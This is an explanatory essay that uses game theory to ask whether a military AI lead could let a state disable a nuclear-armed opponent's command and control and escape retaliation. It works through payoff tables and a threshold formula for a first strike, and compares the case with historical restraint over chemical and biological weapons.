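# Nuclear deterrence and military AI that could seize an opponent's command and control: the game theory

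## Deterrence by retaliation and the claim about military AI

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm to it from acting exceed the expected gain. Between nuclear-armed states, that harm comes from retaliation. If the victim of a nuclear attack can still respond with devastating force, the attacker brings about its own destruction. When each of two states can destroy the other even after being attacked first, strategists call the situation mutually assured destruction.

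Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat nuclear deterrence as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war against each other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They also note its limits. American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, and nobody would have believed an American threat to start a nuclear war over it.

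Nuclear weapons limit how hard a strong state can press a weaker one that has them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of Russia in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has no leverage on matters that Russian leaders care about enough to risk nuclear escalation. The argument about military AI is that a large enough technological lead could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give a weaker state.

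### What has to survive an attack

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Governments guard against a disarming strike, a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate, by hiding, moving and hardening their weapons and by keeping several kinds. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses one submarine may gain nothing.

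In the 1950s many people thought deterrence followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, attacked that belief in an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. The RAND text of the essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), discusses an example from the journalist Richard Rovere in which the Russians have ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans have ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought aggression would still be folly, since ten hydrogen bombs do terrible damage. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. He estimated that even if the Americans dispersed the bombers to ten places, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance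 of surviving the attack aimed at it. Any bomber already in the air would then have to get through alerted air defences.

A large arsenal can also fail to deter, because one outdated atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its bomber and missile programmes. Wohlstetter thought this confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. A count of warheads is therefore a poor measure of deterrence without an estimate of how many would survive an attack and whether anyone could use them.

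Wohlstetter broke that calculation into six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate, which means that someone must make the decision and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory;
- get past fighters and missile defences;
- destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered, dispersed or evacuated.

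It has to clear all six hurdles, and a design that helps with one often hurts with another. Missile submarines, then a new idea, looked excellent for surviving an attack. But Wohlstetter warned that they and every other mobile platform would have severe trouble receiving the order to fire, since an enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent the orders.

The third hurdle depends on command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and communications that a leadership uses to order its forces to act. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command and control. Force management and planning go on in peacetime, while monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision matter most in an attack. A submarine that survives with all its missiles cannot retaliate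 if nobody with authority is alive to give the order, or if the order cannot reach it, unless the government has arranged in advance for its crew to fire without an order.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, named three ways an attacker could escape retaliation: destroy the victim's entire arsenal, disable the networks that carry nuclear decisions to the forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launches. An attacker could also combine them. With better missile defence, for example, it would have to find and destroy fewer weapons beforehand.

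### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice, and a payoff is how good or bad a given combination of choices is for a player. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road, and each earns $1,000 a day at the usual price. If one owner cuts the price and the other doesn't, the first takes most of the customers and earns $1,400, while the other earns $300. But each owner can see the other's sign and plans to match any cut at once, after which both would earn $700. A cut would therefore reduce an owner's earnings from $1,000 to $700, so neither has a reason to make one, and the usual price is an equilibrium.

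Now suppose one owner is away, the clerk can't change the price without the owner's permission, and the telephone line is down. The station has as much petrol as before, but its rival can cut its own price and collect $1,400 until the line is restored. The old equilibrium no longer holds, even though the station has lost only the owner's ability to give the clerk instructions.

In the nuclear case, two governments each choose whether to wait or strike. As long as a strike brings devastating retaliation, each does better to wait while the other waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, uses this standoff as a comparison. With a credible second strike, waiting means survival and the status quo holds. A chance of disarming the opponent weakens the reason to wait. How large that chance must be before striking becomes the better choice depends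 on what the attacker would gain, what it would lose to retaliation and what it would lose through the strike itself.

The nuclear game differs from the petrol station game in two ways. First, a station owner who matches a price cut earns $700 instead of $300, so the rival has no reason to doubt that the owner will match it, but a government whose cities already lie in ruins gains far less by retaliating. Second, an order to retaliate may not get through. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on the attacker expecting, before striking, that someone will give the order anyway and that the forces will receive it.

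The payoff from waiting can also change. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". He could imagine Soviet leaders judging a surprise strike less dangerous than waiting if they faced a disastrous defeat in a regional war or feared an American attack. A secure second strike makes attacking look terrible, but it cannot guarantee that waiting will always look better.

### The claim about AI, step by step

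The claim that AI could end mutually assured destruction comes in stronger and weaker versions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) has a mild one, that AI in an adversary's hands could pose new threats to command and control. The boldest early statement came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A state with a lead of a couple of years, perhaps only of months, could then take out an opponent's nuclear forces before they fired. The versions share a structure:

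1. One state gains a large lead in AI.
2. It turns the lead into a working military capability, such as superhuman hacking or swarms of autonomous drones.
3. With that capability it disables the opponent's nuclear command and control, or destroys or neutralises the weapons.
4. The opponent cannot retaliate, or can do so only on a scale the attacker will accept.
5. The attacker knows this in advance, and fear of retaliation no longer holds it back.

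Each step is a separate claim, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the next. Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology lost 292 troops and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. That is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides no evidence about whether such a lead can prevent nuclear retaliation.

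Turning a lead in AI into a usable weapon takes time, but how much is disputed. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) assume, for illustration, that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first deployed. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy quoted in the paper, thinks the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compares a force that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. None of the senior officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt confident predicting the outcome.

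Proponents differ most over how the opponent would lose its weapons or its command.

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip in and sabotage the nuclear forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, which would make vast satellite networks and missile defences affordable. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack early-warning systems outright, but might confuse or delay them. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, includes leadership groups, and so the people who would order retaliation, among the moving targets that AI now helps armed forces to track.

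Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more tentative. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that he is "not totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold against very powerful AI. He mentions attacks on submarines, influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons systems, and cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. Blinding the satellites could stop the victim from firing before the incoming warheads land, but it would not affect any weapons that survived the impact or the means of ordering their use.

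The routes differ, so a good argument against one does not necessarily rule out the others. Goldstein and Salib observe that nuclear weapons are primitive by present standards, are not connected to any network, and cannot be hacked directly. This is a strong reason to think a cyberattack on the weapons themselves would fail. It is a weaker reason to dismiss an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders, which Goldstein and Salib accept may be possible, and it does not apply to a drone attack.

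The final step depends on what the attacker believes. Lalwani asks us to imagine an adviser telling the American president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and whether the president would accept that without question. An attacker who doubts such a system is still deterred, even if it would work. A leader might also start a nuclear war by wrongly trusting one.

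The five steps together are less likely to hold than any one of them alone. For illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance of coming true given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. A persuasive case for the early steps is therefore not enough reason to accept the conclusion.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A state could gain an enormous military advantage from AI and still face nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance, ending mutually assured destruction, and can impose its will on its rivals.

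Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate subnuclear dominance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. They also list capabilities that might erode mutually assured destruction, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, the ability to pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike. They add a "fog of war machine", which would generate deceptions elaborate enough to undermine an opponent's grasp of what is happening.

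Cyberweapons and drones, the two capabilities cited most often in the popular version of the claim, are therefore among those that leave deterrence intact. Aschenbrenner would disagree, since he describes hackers shutting down whole armed forces and drones attacking the nuclear arsenal. The disagreement is over what these weapons could reach. A cyberattack that blacks out a country's power grid and one that stops its leaders from ordering a launch may require the same skills, but only the second affects the country's ability to retaliate. Of the listed capabilities that might end mutual assured destruction, the deception machine is the closest to an attack on command and control, but it confuses leaders without necessarily cutting them off from their forces.

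*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a related term, "decisive strategic advantage", as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Here "decisive advantage" means only a military lead large enough to remove the opponent's ability to retaliate. Such a lead might last only until the opponent changed its codes or sent more submarines to sea, but even a brief lead is enough for a disarming strike if the attacker recognises it and dares to use it.

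The two tiers have very different consequences for the state that falls behind. Goldstein and Salib expect that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race would lose much of its power to act abroad. It could still defend its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for instance. If deterrence fails, the leading state could demand tribute under threat of annihilation, or annex large parts of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals who foresee a strategic monopoly will sabotage the AI project leading to it before that project is complete.

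## Calculating when a first strike pays

A first strike makes sense when the attacker can expect to do better by striking than by waiting. Calculating this requires a number, called a payoff, for each way the confrontation could end. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the ones used here are illustrative. The conclusions depend on which outcomes each side prefers, and roughly by how much.

Two governments, Row and Column, each choose whether to wait or strike. Waiting means not attacking first, but retaliating if attacked and still able to. Each table cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. Peace gives both a payoff of 0. Suffering a full nuclear attack lowers a government's payoff by 1,000, mounting a strike lowers it by 10, and disarming the opponent raises it by 100.

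### Secure retaliation

Suppose first that neither side can do anything about the other's ability to retaliate.

| | Column waits | Column strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 0, 0 | −1,000, −1,010 |
| **Row strikes** | −1,010, −1,000 | −1,010, −1,010 |

If Row strikes while Column waits, Column's weapons survive and destroy Row's cities, and the attack itself adds to Row's losses. If Column strikes, Row loses 1,000 by waiting and 1,010 by striking too. Row therefore does better to wait whatever Column does, and the same is true of Column, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait.

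Neither government has to trust the other for deterrence to work. In his 1960 RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg drew up a similar table for the United States and the Soviet Union. He pointed out that as the American retaliatory force became harder to destroy, Soviet leaders would come closer to preferring to wait even if they were certain of an American attack, because striking first would not reduce the damage they suffered.

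Ellsberg also suggested measuring how reliable deterrence is by the gap between the payoffs from waiting and striking. In this table, the gap is 1,010 if the opponent waits. With a gap that wide, a strike would still look like a mistake even if the attacker's circumstances changed a good deal or the defender had badly misjudged them.

### Limited damage: the stag hunt

Few arsenals are that secure. A surprise attack might destroy bombers on the runway and some missiles in their silos, which would reduce the retaliation without preventing it.

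| | Column waits | Column strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 0, 0 | −1,000, −800 |
| **Row strikes** | −800, −1,000 | −900, −900 |

Attacking a waiting opponent is still disastrous, since it lowers the attacker's payoff from 0 to −800. But if Column is going to strike, Row now loses 900 by striking and 1,000 by waiting. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both strike, because in either case neither side gains by changing its move alone.

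Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Each prefers half a stag to a hare, but a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, applies the same game to mutually assured destruction. A government loses 2 if it attacks an opponent that waits, 5 if it waits while the opponent attacks, and 4 if both attack. The author calls it a "Harmony" game when retaliation is perfectly secure, but thinks no real arsenal is that secure.

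In a stag hunt, a player's only reason to strike is that it expects the other side to strike. With the payoffs in the table, striking is the better choice for Row only if it thinks the chance of Column attacking is above about 89 per cent.

An advantage in striking first is not enough to make war rational. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) analysed surprise attack with payoffs of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise, 0 if both sides attack and −0.5 for the victim of a surprise. He assumed that if both governments could see that joint restraint was best for each of them, they would choose it. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, first published in 1989, Powell (2014) studied games that remain completely stable even though each side has an advantage in striking first.

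### Two disarming strikes: the prisoner's dilemma

The position is much worse if each side can disarm the other.

| | Column waits | Column strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 0, 0 | −1,000, 90 |
| **Row strikes** | 90, −1,000 | −500, −500 |

A strike against a waiting opponent now has a payoff of 90, which is the gain of 100 minus 10 for carrying out the attack. If both sides strike at once, each destroys some of the other's forces and is hit by the rest. The payoff of −500 for each side in this case is a rough guess, close to the average of the payoffs for disarming the opponent (90) and being disarmed (−1,000). Row does better to strike if Column waits, since 90 is more than 0, and also if Column strikes, since −500 is more than −1,000. The same is true for Column, so both strike and lose 500, although each would have received 0 if both had waited.

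This is a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than mutual restraint would, and a promise to wait is not credible because each side would gain by breaking it. But in the stag hunt, a government that trusted the other's promise would have no reason to break its own.

The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, thought the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma and favoured an immediate attack. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that von Neumann's logic was right so long as the players care only about themselves and there is "some possibility" of destroying the other side's forces or its will to retaliate. Since the attack never came, Field concludes that real leaders were not self-interested in the way the theory assumes.

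Nuclear deterrence is a prisoner's dilemma only if striking a waiting opponent is worth more than peace on average. Some possibility of disarming the opponent is not enough, because a small chance of winning 90 does not make up for a large chance of losing 1,010. Once both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack, even selfish leaders had good reason to wait, so restraint in those decades is weak evidence that leaders were unselfish.

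A government that would gain from striking first may not be sure that it will go first. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, Canavan (2001) modelled two equal nuclear forces that decide whether to enter a confrontation. If they enter, chance determines which side can strike first. With five warheads on each vulnerable missile, Canavan put the cost of striking first at 0.33 and the cost of being struck first at 0.74. Doing nothing cost 0.38, because he counted a failure to damage the opponent as a cost. A side that was certain of going first would therefore enter. At even odds, the expected cost of entering is about 0.54, so both sides stay out. A side would enter only if it put its chance of going first above 0.88.

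### When only one side can disarm the other

The argument about military AI concerns a state with a large lead, so the capability would probably be one-sided, at least for a time. Suppose Row can disarm Column, but Column cannot disarm Row. Column has no reason to attack, since attacking would subtract 10 from its payoff and bring the same retaliation. Row knows this and strikes. Row gains 90, Column loses 1,000, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice.

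The result changes if Column can limit the damage to itself by firing before its weapons are lost. Suppose Column loses 1,000 if it waits while Row strikes, but each side loses 900 if both strike. Row still does better by striking, whatever Column does. Column can see that, so it strikes too, and each loses 900. If Row's weapons had not been good enough to disarm Column, the two could have stayed at peace and lost nothing.

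Schelling noticed this effect and recommended that a government in Row's position weaken its own capacity for surprise in a way the opponent can see, or even pay to improve the opponent's warning system. The advice assumes that the opponent would otherwise have the time and means to fire. If Row's attack came as a complete surprise and worked at once, Column would never get to choose whether to fire, and Row would not have this reason for restraint.

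Canavan found a similar tension between a strong side and a weak one. The strong side can deliver a heavy first strike with a small fraction of its forces, while the weak side could retaliate only feebly even with everything it has. This tempts the strong side to attack and the weak side to pre-empt. In his model, deterrence holds for both sides when the weaker arsenal is medium-sized, but the strong side's incentive to strike grows when that arsenal is very small.

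### The threshold probability

The tables treat a disarming strike as something that either works or does not. A real attacker would have to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that a first strike disarms the opponent completely. *V* is the attacker's gain if it does, *D* is the attacker's loss if retaliation comes, and *I* is the cost of mounting the strike, which the attacker pays either way. The expected payoff from striking is

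*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.

Waiting is worth 0, so the attacker is indifferent between the two when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0.

Multiplying out the bracket gives *pV* − *D* + *pD* − *I* = 0, and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*V* + *D*) = *D* + *I*. The threshold, written *p*\*, is therefore

*p*\* = (*D* + *I*) / (*V* + *D*).

The threshold *p*\* is the probability of success above which striking is better than waiting. With *V* = 100, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, it is 1,010 divided by 1,100, or about 0.918. If *D* is 10,000, it rises to about 0.991. The highest chance of failure the attacker can accept therefore falls from about one in 12 to about one in 112.

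The tables show the payoffs at the two extremes of *p*. A strike is worth −1,010 when *p* is 0, as it is against an opponent with secure retaliation, and 90 when *p* is 1.

A larger prize lowers the threshold. If *V* and *D* were both 1,000, *p*\* would be 0.505, and a strike would be worthwhile at little better than even odds. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that leaders would often think the advantages of a first strike outweighed its risks and disadvantages. In the formula's terms, he doubts that *V* is often large compared with *D*.

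The underlying condition comes from David Tan, who in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* solves it for the prize instead of the probability:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

In this form *V*\* is the smallest gain that would justify an attack. It rises with *D*, and rises without limit as secure retaliation pushes *p* towards 0. With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, the attacker would need a gain of 1,020 if its chance of success were one in two, 9,100 if it were one in ten, and 100,000 if it were one in a hundred.

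A footnote in Schelling's book contains an equivalent test. He valued peace at 1, an attack that fails to surprise the opponent at 0, and victory at *h*. Joint restraint is best for both sides as long as the probability of success times *h* is less than 1. On that scale, the illustrative payoffs make *h* about 1.09, so the threshold probability of success, 1/*h*, is again about 0.918.

*p* is different from the share of the opponent's weapons that a strike would destroy. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 separate weapons and has a 99 per cent chance against each, independently of the others. On average it would destroy 99 of them, but the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. To reach a *p* of 0.918, it would need about a 99.91 per cent chance against each weapon. Attacking command and control is attractive partly because an attacker who stopped the launch order from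 reaching any of the weapons would not have to find and destroy each one.

An attacker would also have to know *p*, with little room for error. When *D* is 1,000, an attacker that believed its chance of success was 0.95 would strike, but if the true chance was 0.85, it should have waited. Fearon points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it in the real world. He cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

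### What the formula leaves out

The formula is simple and leaves out several things leaders would care about. Most of these raise the threshold for a first strike, though some lower it.

**Attitudes to risk.** Tan's players are risk-neutral, so they treat a certain loss of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equally bad. Leaders who dread catastrophe more would need a higher *p* to strike first. If they counted the loss from retaliation as twice its nominal size, the threshold would rise from 0.918 to 0.957. A leader who likes to gamble would accept a lower threshold. Fearon notes that strategists have argued since the nuclear age began over how much to fear such leaders.

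Adjusting the threshold for a leader's risk aversion can count that aversion twice. Ellsberg defined his payoffs as utilities, numbers that describe how a decision-maker ranks gambles as well as outcomes. If *V* and *D* are utilities in this sense, they already include the leader's dislike of risk, and the threshold needs no further adjustment.

**Partial damage.** In the formula, a strike that fails to disarm the opponent completely incurs the full *D*. In practice, such a strike might still destroy much of the retaliatory force, which would reduce the attacker's loss and lower the threshold. If the total loss from a failed strike were 800, as in the stag hunt, instead of 1,010, the threshold would fall only to about 0.90. If it were 110, the threshold would be 0.55.

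Even those figures may exaggerate the effect, because harm does not shrink in proportion to the number of warheads. The first few to reach large cities would do much of the damage that a government fears. Powell (2003) reached a similar conclusion about an American national missile defence against new nuclear states. The defence would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make such a state more likely to back down in a crisis, but these effects would be modest unless the defence were very good.

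A leader may think it wrong to attack millions of people who have not attacked first. The formula omits this moral penalty, which works like an addition to *I*. A penalty of 50 raises the threshold from 0.918 to 0.964. A penalty of 90 cancels the whole net gain, so the leader would not strike even if certain of success.

The best historical test is the period just after 1945, when the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none. With *D* at 0, the illustrative threshold is only 0.1, yet the United States did not attack. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university notes, lists the American monopoly as stable because it measures instability by multiplying together the two sides' advantages from striking first, and the Soviet advantage was zero. This explains why neither side feared a surprise attack by the other enough to pre-empt it, but not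 why the United States left a weaker rival alone.

According to a summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute American restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. According to Field, Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a preventive or pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union, but neither would approve an unprovoked one. Military weakness may also explain the restraint in the first years. The American arsenal could do only modest damage then, so an attack might not have won the war easily, and *V* may have been small or *I* large. The episode shows that leaders do not always attack a rival that lacks nuclear weapons, but it cannot show how much of the restraint was moral.

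AI might also weaken this restraint. Pimpale writes that Cold War planners expected even a perfect disarming strike to kill tens of millions of people through fallout. He thinks missiles accurate to within a few metres could disarm an opponent with very small warheads and tens of thousands of deaths, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars. A moral penalty that depends on the number of dead would then be smaller.

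Other states usually make an attack less attractive. The victim's nuclear-armed allies might retaliate, and neutral governments might arm themselves against the attacker. If such reactions cut the value of victory from 100 to 50, the threshold would rise to 0.962.

A third state might also deliberately provoke a war between two others with an attack whose origin is unclear. Schelling credits this idea to the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns. Canavan calculated that adding a third nuclear power has little effect on the balance between two strong ones. The third power may itself be in danger if its arsenal is small, because a strong state could attack it with a fraction of its own forces and expect little retaliation.

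The formula gives peace a value of 0, but a government may expect waiting to leave it better or worse off. If an attacker facing defeat in a regional war, as in Wohlstetter's example, expected waiting to be worth -200, its threshold for striking first would fall from 0.918 to about 0.736.

A state that could disarm its rival might also gain more from peace. Pimpale expects such a state to have enormous leverage even if it never fires a weapon. If threats alone would bring it concessions worth 60, a strike would have to do better than 60 instead of 0, and the threshold would rise to about 0.973.

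## Comparing AI attacks with chemical and biological attacks by the retaliation they leave possible

Chemical and biological weapons can kill a great many people without disarming a nuclear-armed state. If an attacker gassed several of the state's cities, its missiles in silos would still work, its submarines would still be at sea, and surviving officials could still order them to fire. The probability of disarming the victim completely, *p*, would be barely above zero. At a *p* of 0.01, with the payoffs used above (a gain of 100, a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 10), the attack's expected payoff is −999.

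An attack on nuclear command and control might kill nobody and still threaten deterrence much more than a chemical or biological attack would. Silos, submarines and bombers depend on orders from the same few people, so an attacker who stopped those orders could make all three unusable at once. A government can still choose whether to retaliate after a gas attack, but if it has lost its command system it may be unable to, even if it wants to.

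### Three arsenals and one chain of command

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several parts meant to back each other up. For example, if a hospital's main generator and its two spares all draw fuel from one tank, a leak in the tank stops all three.

Suppose a state has three arsenals, and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, well below the 0.918 threshold at which a first strike starts to benefit the attacker. To reach that threshold, the attacker would need about a 0.972 chance of disabling each arsenal.

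If the three arsenals share one command system, which the attacker can disable with a probability of 0.95, the attacker's chance of success is above the threshold, even though the weapons are as hard to destroy as before. If retaliation would do ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.991, and a probability of 0.95 is too low.

| What the attacker must disable | Chance of complete success | Value of striking if retaliation costs 1,000 | Value of striking if retaliation costs 10,000 |
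|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate arsenals, 0.9 each | 0.729 | −208 | −2,647 |
| One shared command system, 0.95 | 0.95 | 35 | −415 |
| Two independent command systems, 0.95 each | 0.9025 | −17 | −895 |

The last row adds a second command system that is as vulnerable as the first but fails independently of it. This lowers the attacker's chance of success to 0.9025, so the strike again has a negative expected payoff. A fourth arsenal would reduce the chance of destroying all the weapons from 0.729 to about 0.656, but it would not protect against the loss of a command system that all four shared.

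Independence is a strong assumption for the arsenals too. If the attacker used the same sensors to find all the weapons, its attacks would tend to succeed or fail together. But however closely the results are linked, the chance of disabling every arsenal can't be higher than the chance of disabling the one that is hardest to disable. With 0.9 for each, that chance is at most 0.9, still just under the threshold. Gas is a poor disarming weapon for the same reason. It might kill bomber crews at their bases, but if it has a 1 per cent chance of disabling the submarines at sea, *p* is at most 0.01.

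The figure of 0.95 is invented, so it doesn't show whether anyone could do that to a real command system. An attacker who managed it would also have to keep the system silent, because missiles that have lost contact, unlike destroyed ones, can fire as soon as somebody restores the link.

### Why armies stopped using gas

Almost every major power in the Second World War stockpiled mustard gas, typically tens of thousands of tons, and Britain issued gas masks to its civilians. Yet the armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield.

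One explanation is fear of retaliation in kind. Gas would not have disarmed the other side, which could have retaliated within days from its own stocks. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider this kind of fear the main reason states keep to limits on weapons. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which outlawed gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that they would no longer be bound by the protocol if any country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

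In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs so that Britain could retaliate in kind if Hitler attacked it with biological weapons. Tucker (2000), in *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme, writes that the Americans built a huge plant in Indiana to meet the request, but that it was still gearing up when the war ended.

The historian Bret Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation explains much. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (Devereaux 2020), he points out that the war's main participants were fighting for their existence and had already escalated as far as they could in other ways. He finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with the German army at the gates of Moscow, would have held back a war-winning weapon out of fear or conscience. He argues instead that gas does not win wars for a modern army,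 which depends on moving fast and would be slowed by its own lingering gas. Soldiers can also be protected from gas, though not from a one-ton bomb, with a mask and suit that cost roughly $500 per soldier, less than a rifle.

The example of Stalin is not decisive, since even a desperate army may expect to lose more than it gains once both sides are using gas. But Devereaux's explanation, unlike fear of retaliation, also accounts for why modern armies have refrained from using gas against enemies who could not retaliate with it. In the second battle of Fallujah, American, British and Iraqi forces cleared the city in less than two months with conventional weapons, and gas would have added little.

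In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. Cross and Carus similarly think that governments readily sign treaties against weapons that seem useless to them, and that a taboo explains much less. Tucker gives more weight to moral revulsion, which he traces to an innate aversion to poison and disease and to attempts since the Middle Ages to outlaw toxic weapons.

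Fear of retaliation raises an attacker's expected loss, and a weapon's lack of military value reduces the expected gain. Either can make an attack not worth launching, so the absence of an attack doesn't show which mattered more. The difference matters for military AI because a system that could disable an opponent's nuclear command would be one of the most useful weapons ever built. If governments gave up gas mainly because it was useless, their restraint is no reason to expect them to give up such a system.

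### Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. He extended the decision to toxins (poisons made by living things) the following February. Biberman notes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that no major power had previously abandoned a whole category of weapons unilaterally.

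Nixon's public reason for renouncing biological weapons was that they were unpredictable and might cause uncontrollable epidemics. Tucker called this "demonstrably false". None of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person, and large field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably. In a 1964 trial over the Pacific, an infectious cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it became harmless. American germ weapons were therefore of doubtful use on a battlefield, but they could probably have killed the population of a city.

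William Safire, the White House speechwriter who drafted the renunciation, later recalled Nixon's private reasoning in his column *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*. According to Safire, Nixon thought American biological weapons were worthless as a deterrent because the United States would never use them. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told him.

This is one man's recollection, and it may be too simple. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a guide to the declassified documents, finds that neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentioned the decision in their memoirs. The documents point to other motives. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a review because he expected growing criticism of the programmes, and a panel of the president's science advisers had recommended destroying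 the stocks. Tucker suggests that Nixon may also have hoped to deflect criticism of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, or to persuade poorer countries that biological weapons, a cheap alternative to the atomic bomb, weren't worth having.

These motives are consistent with the remark to Safire. Public criticism may have led Nixon to act in 1969, and the nuclear arsenal allowed him to do so at little risk. A country attacked with biological weapons would still have had its missiles and submarines, and a stock of anthrax would have added almost nothing to its ability to retaliate.

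### Whether anyone would answer gas with nuclear weapons

Nixon's remark assumes that a president would order a nuclear attack in response to a biological one. The formula for a disarming strike similarly assumes that a victim able to retaliate will do so. Nuclear retaliation is plausible after an attack intended to destroy a country's nuclear forces, but less so after a gas attack on troops overseas.

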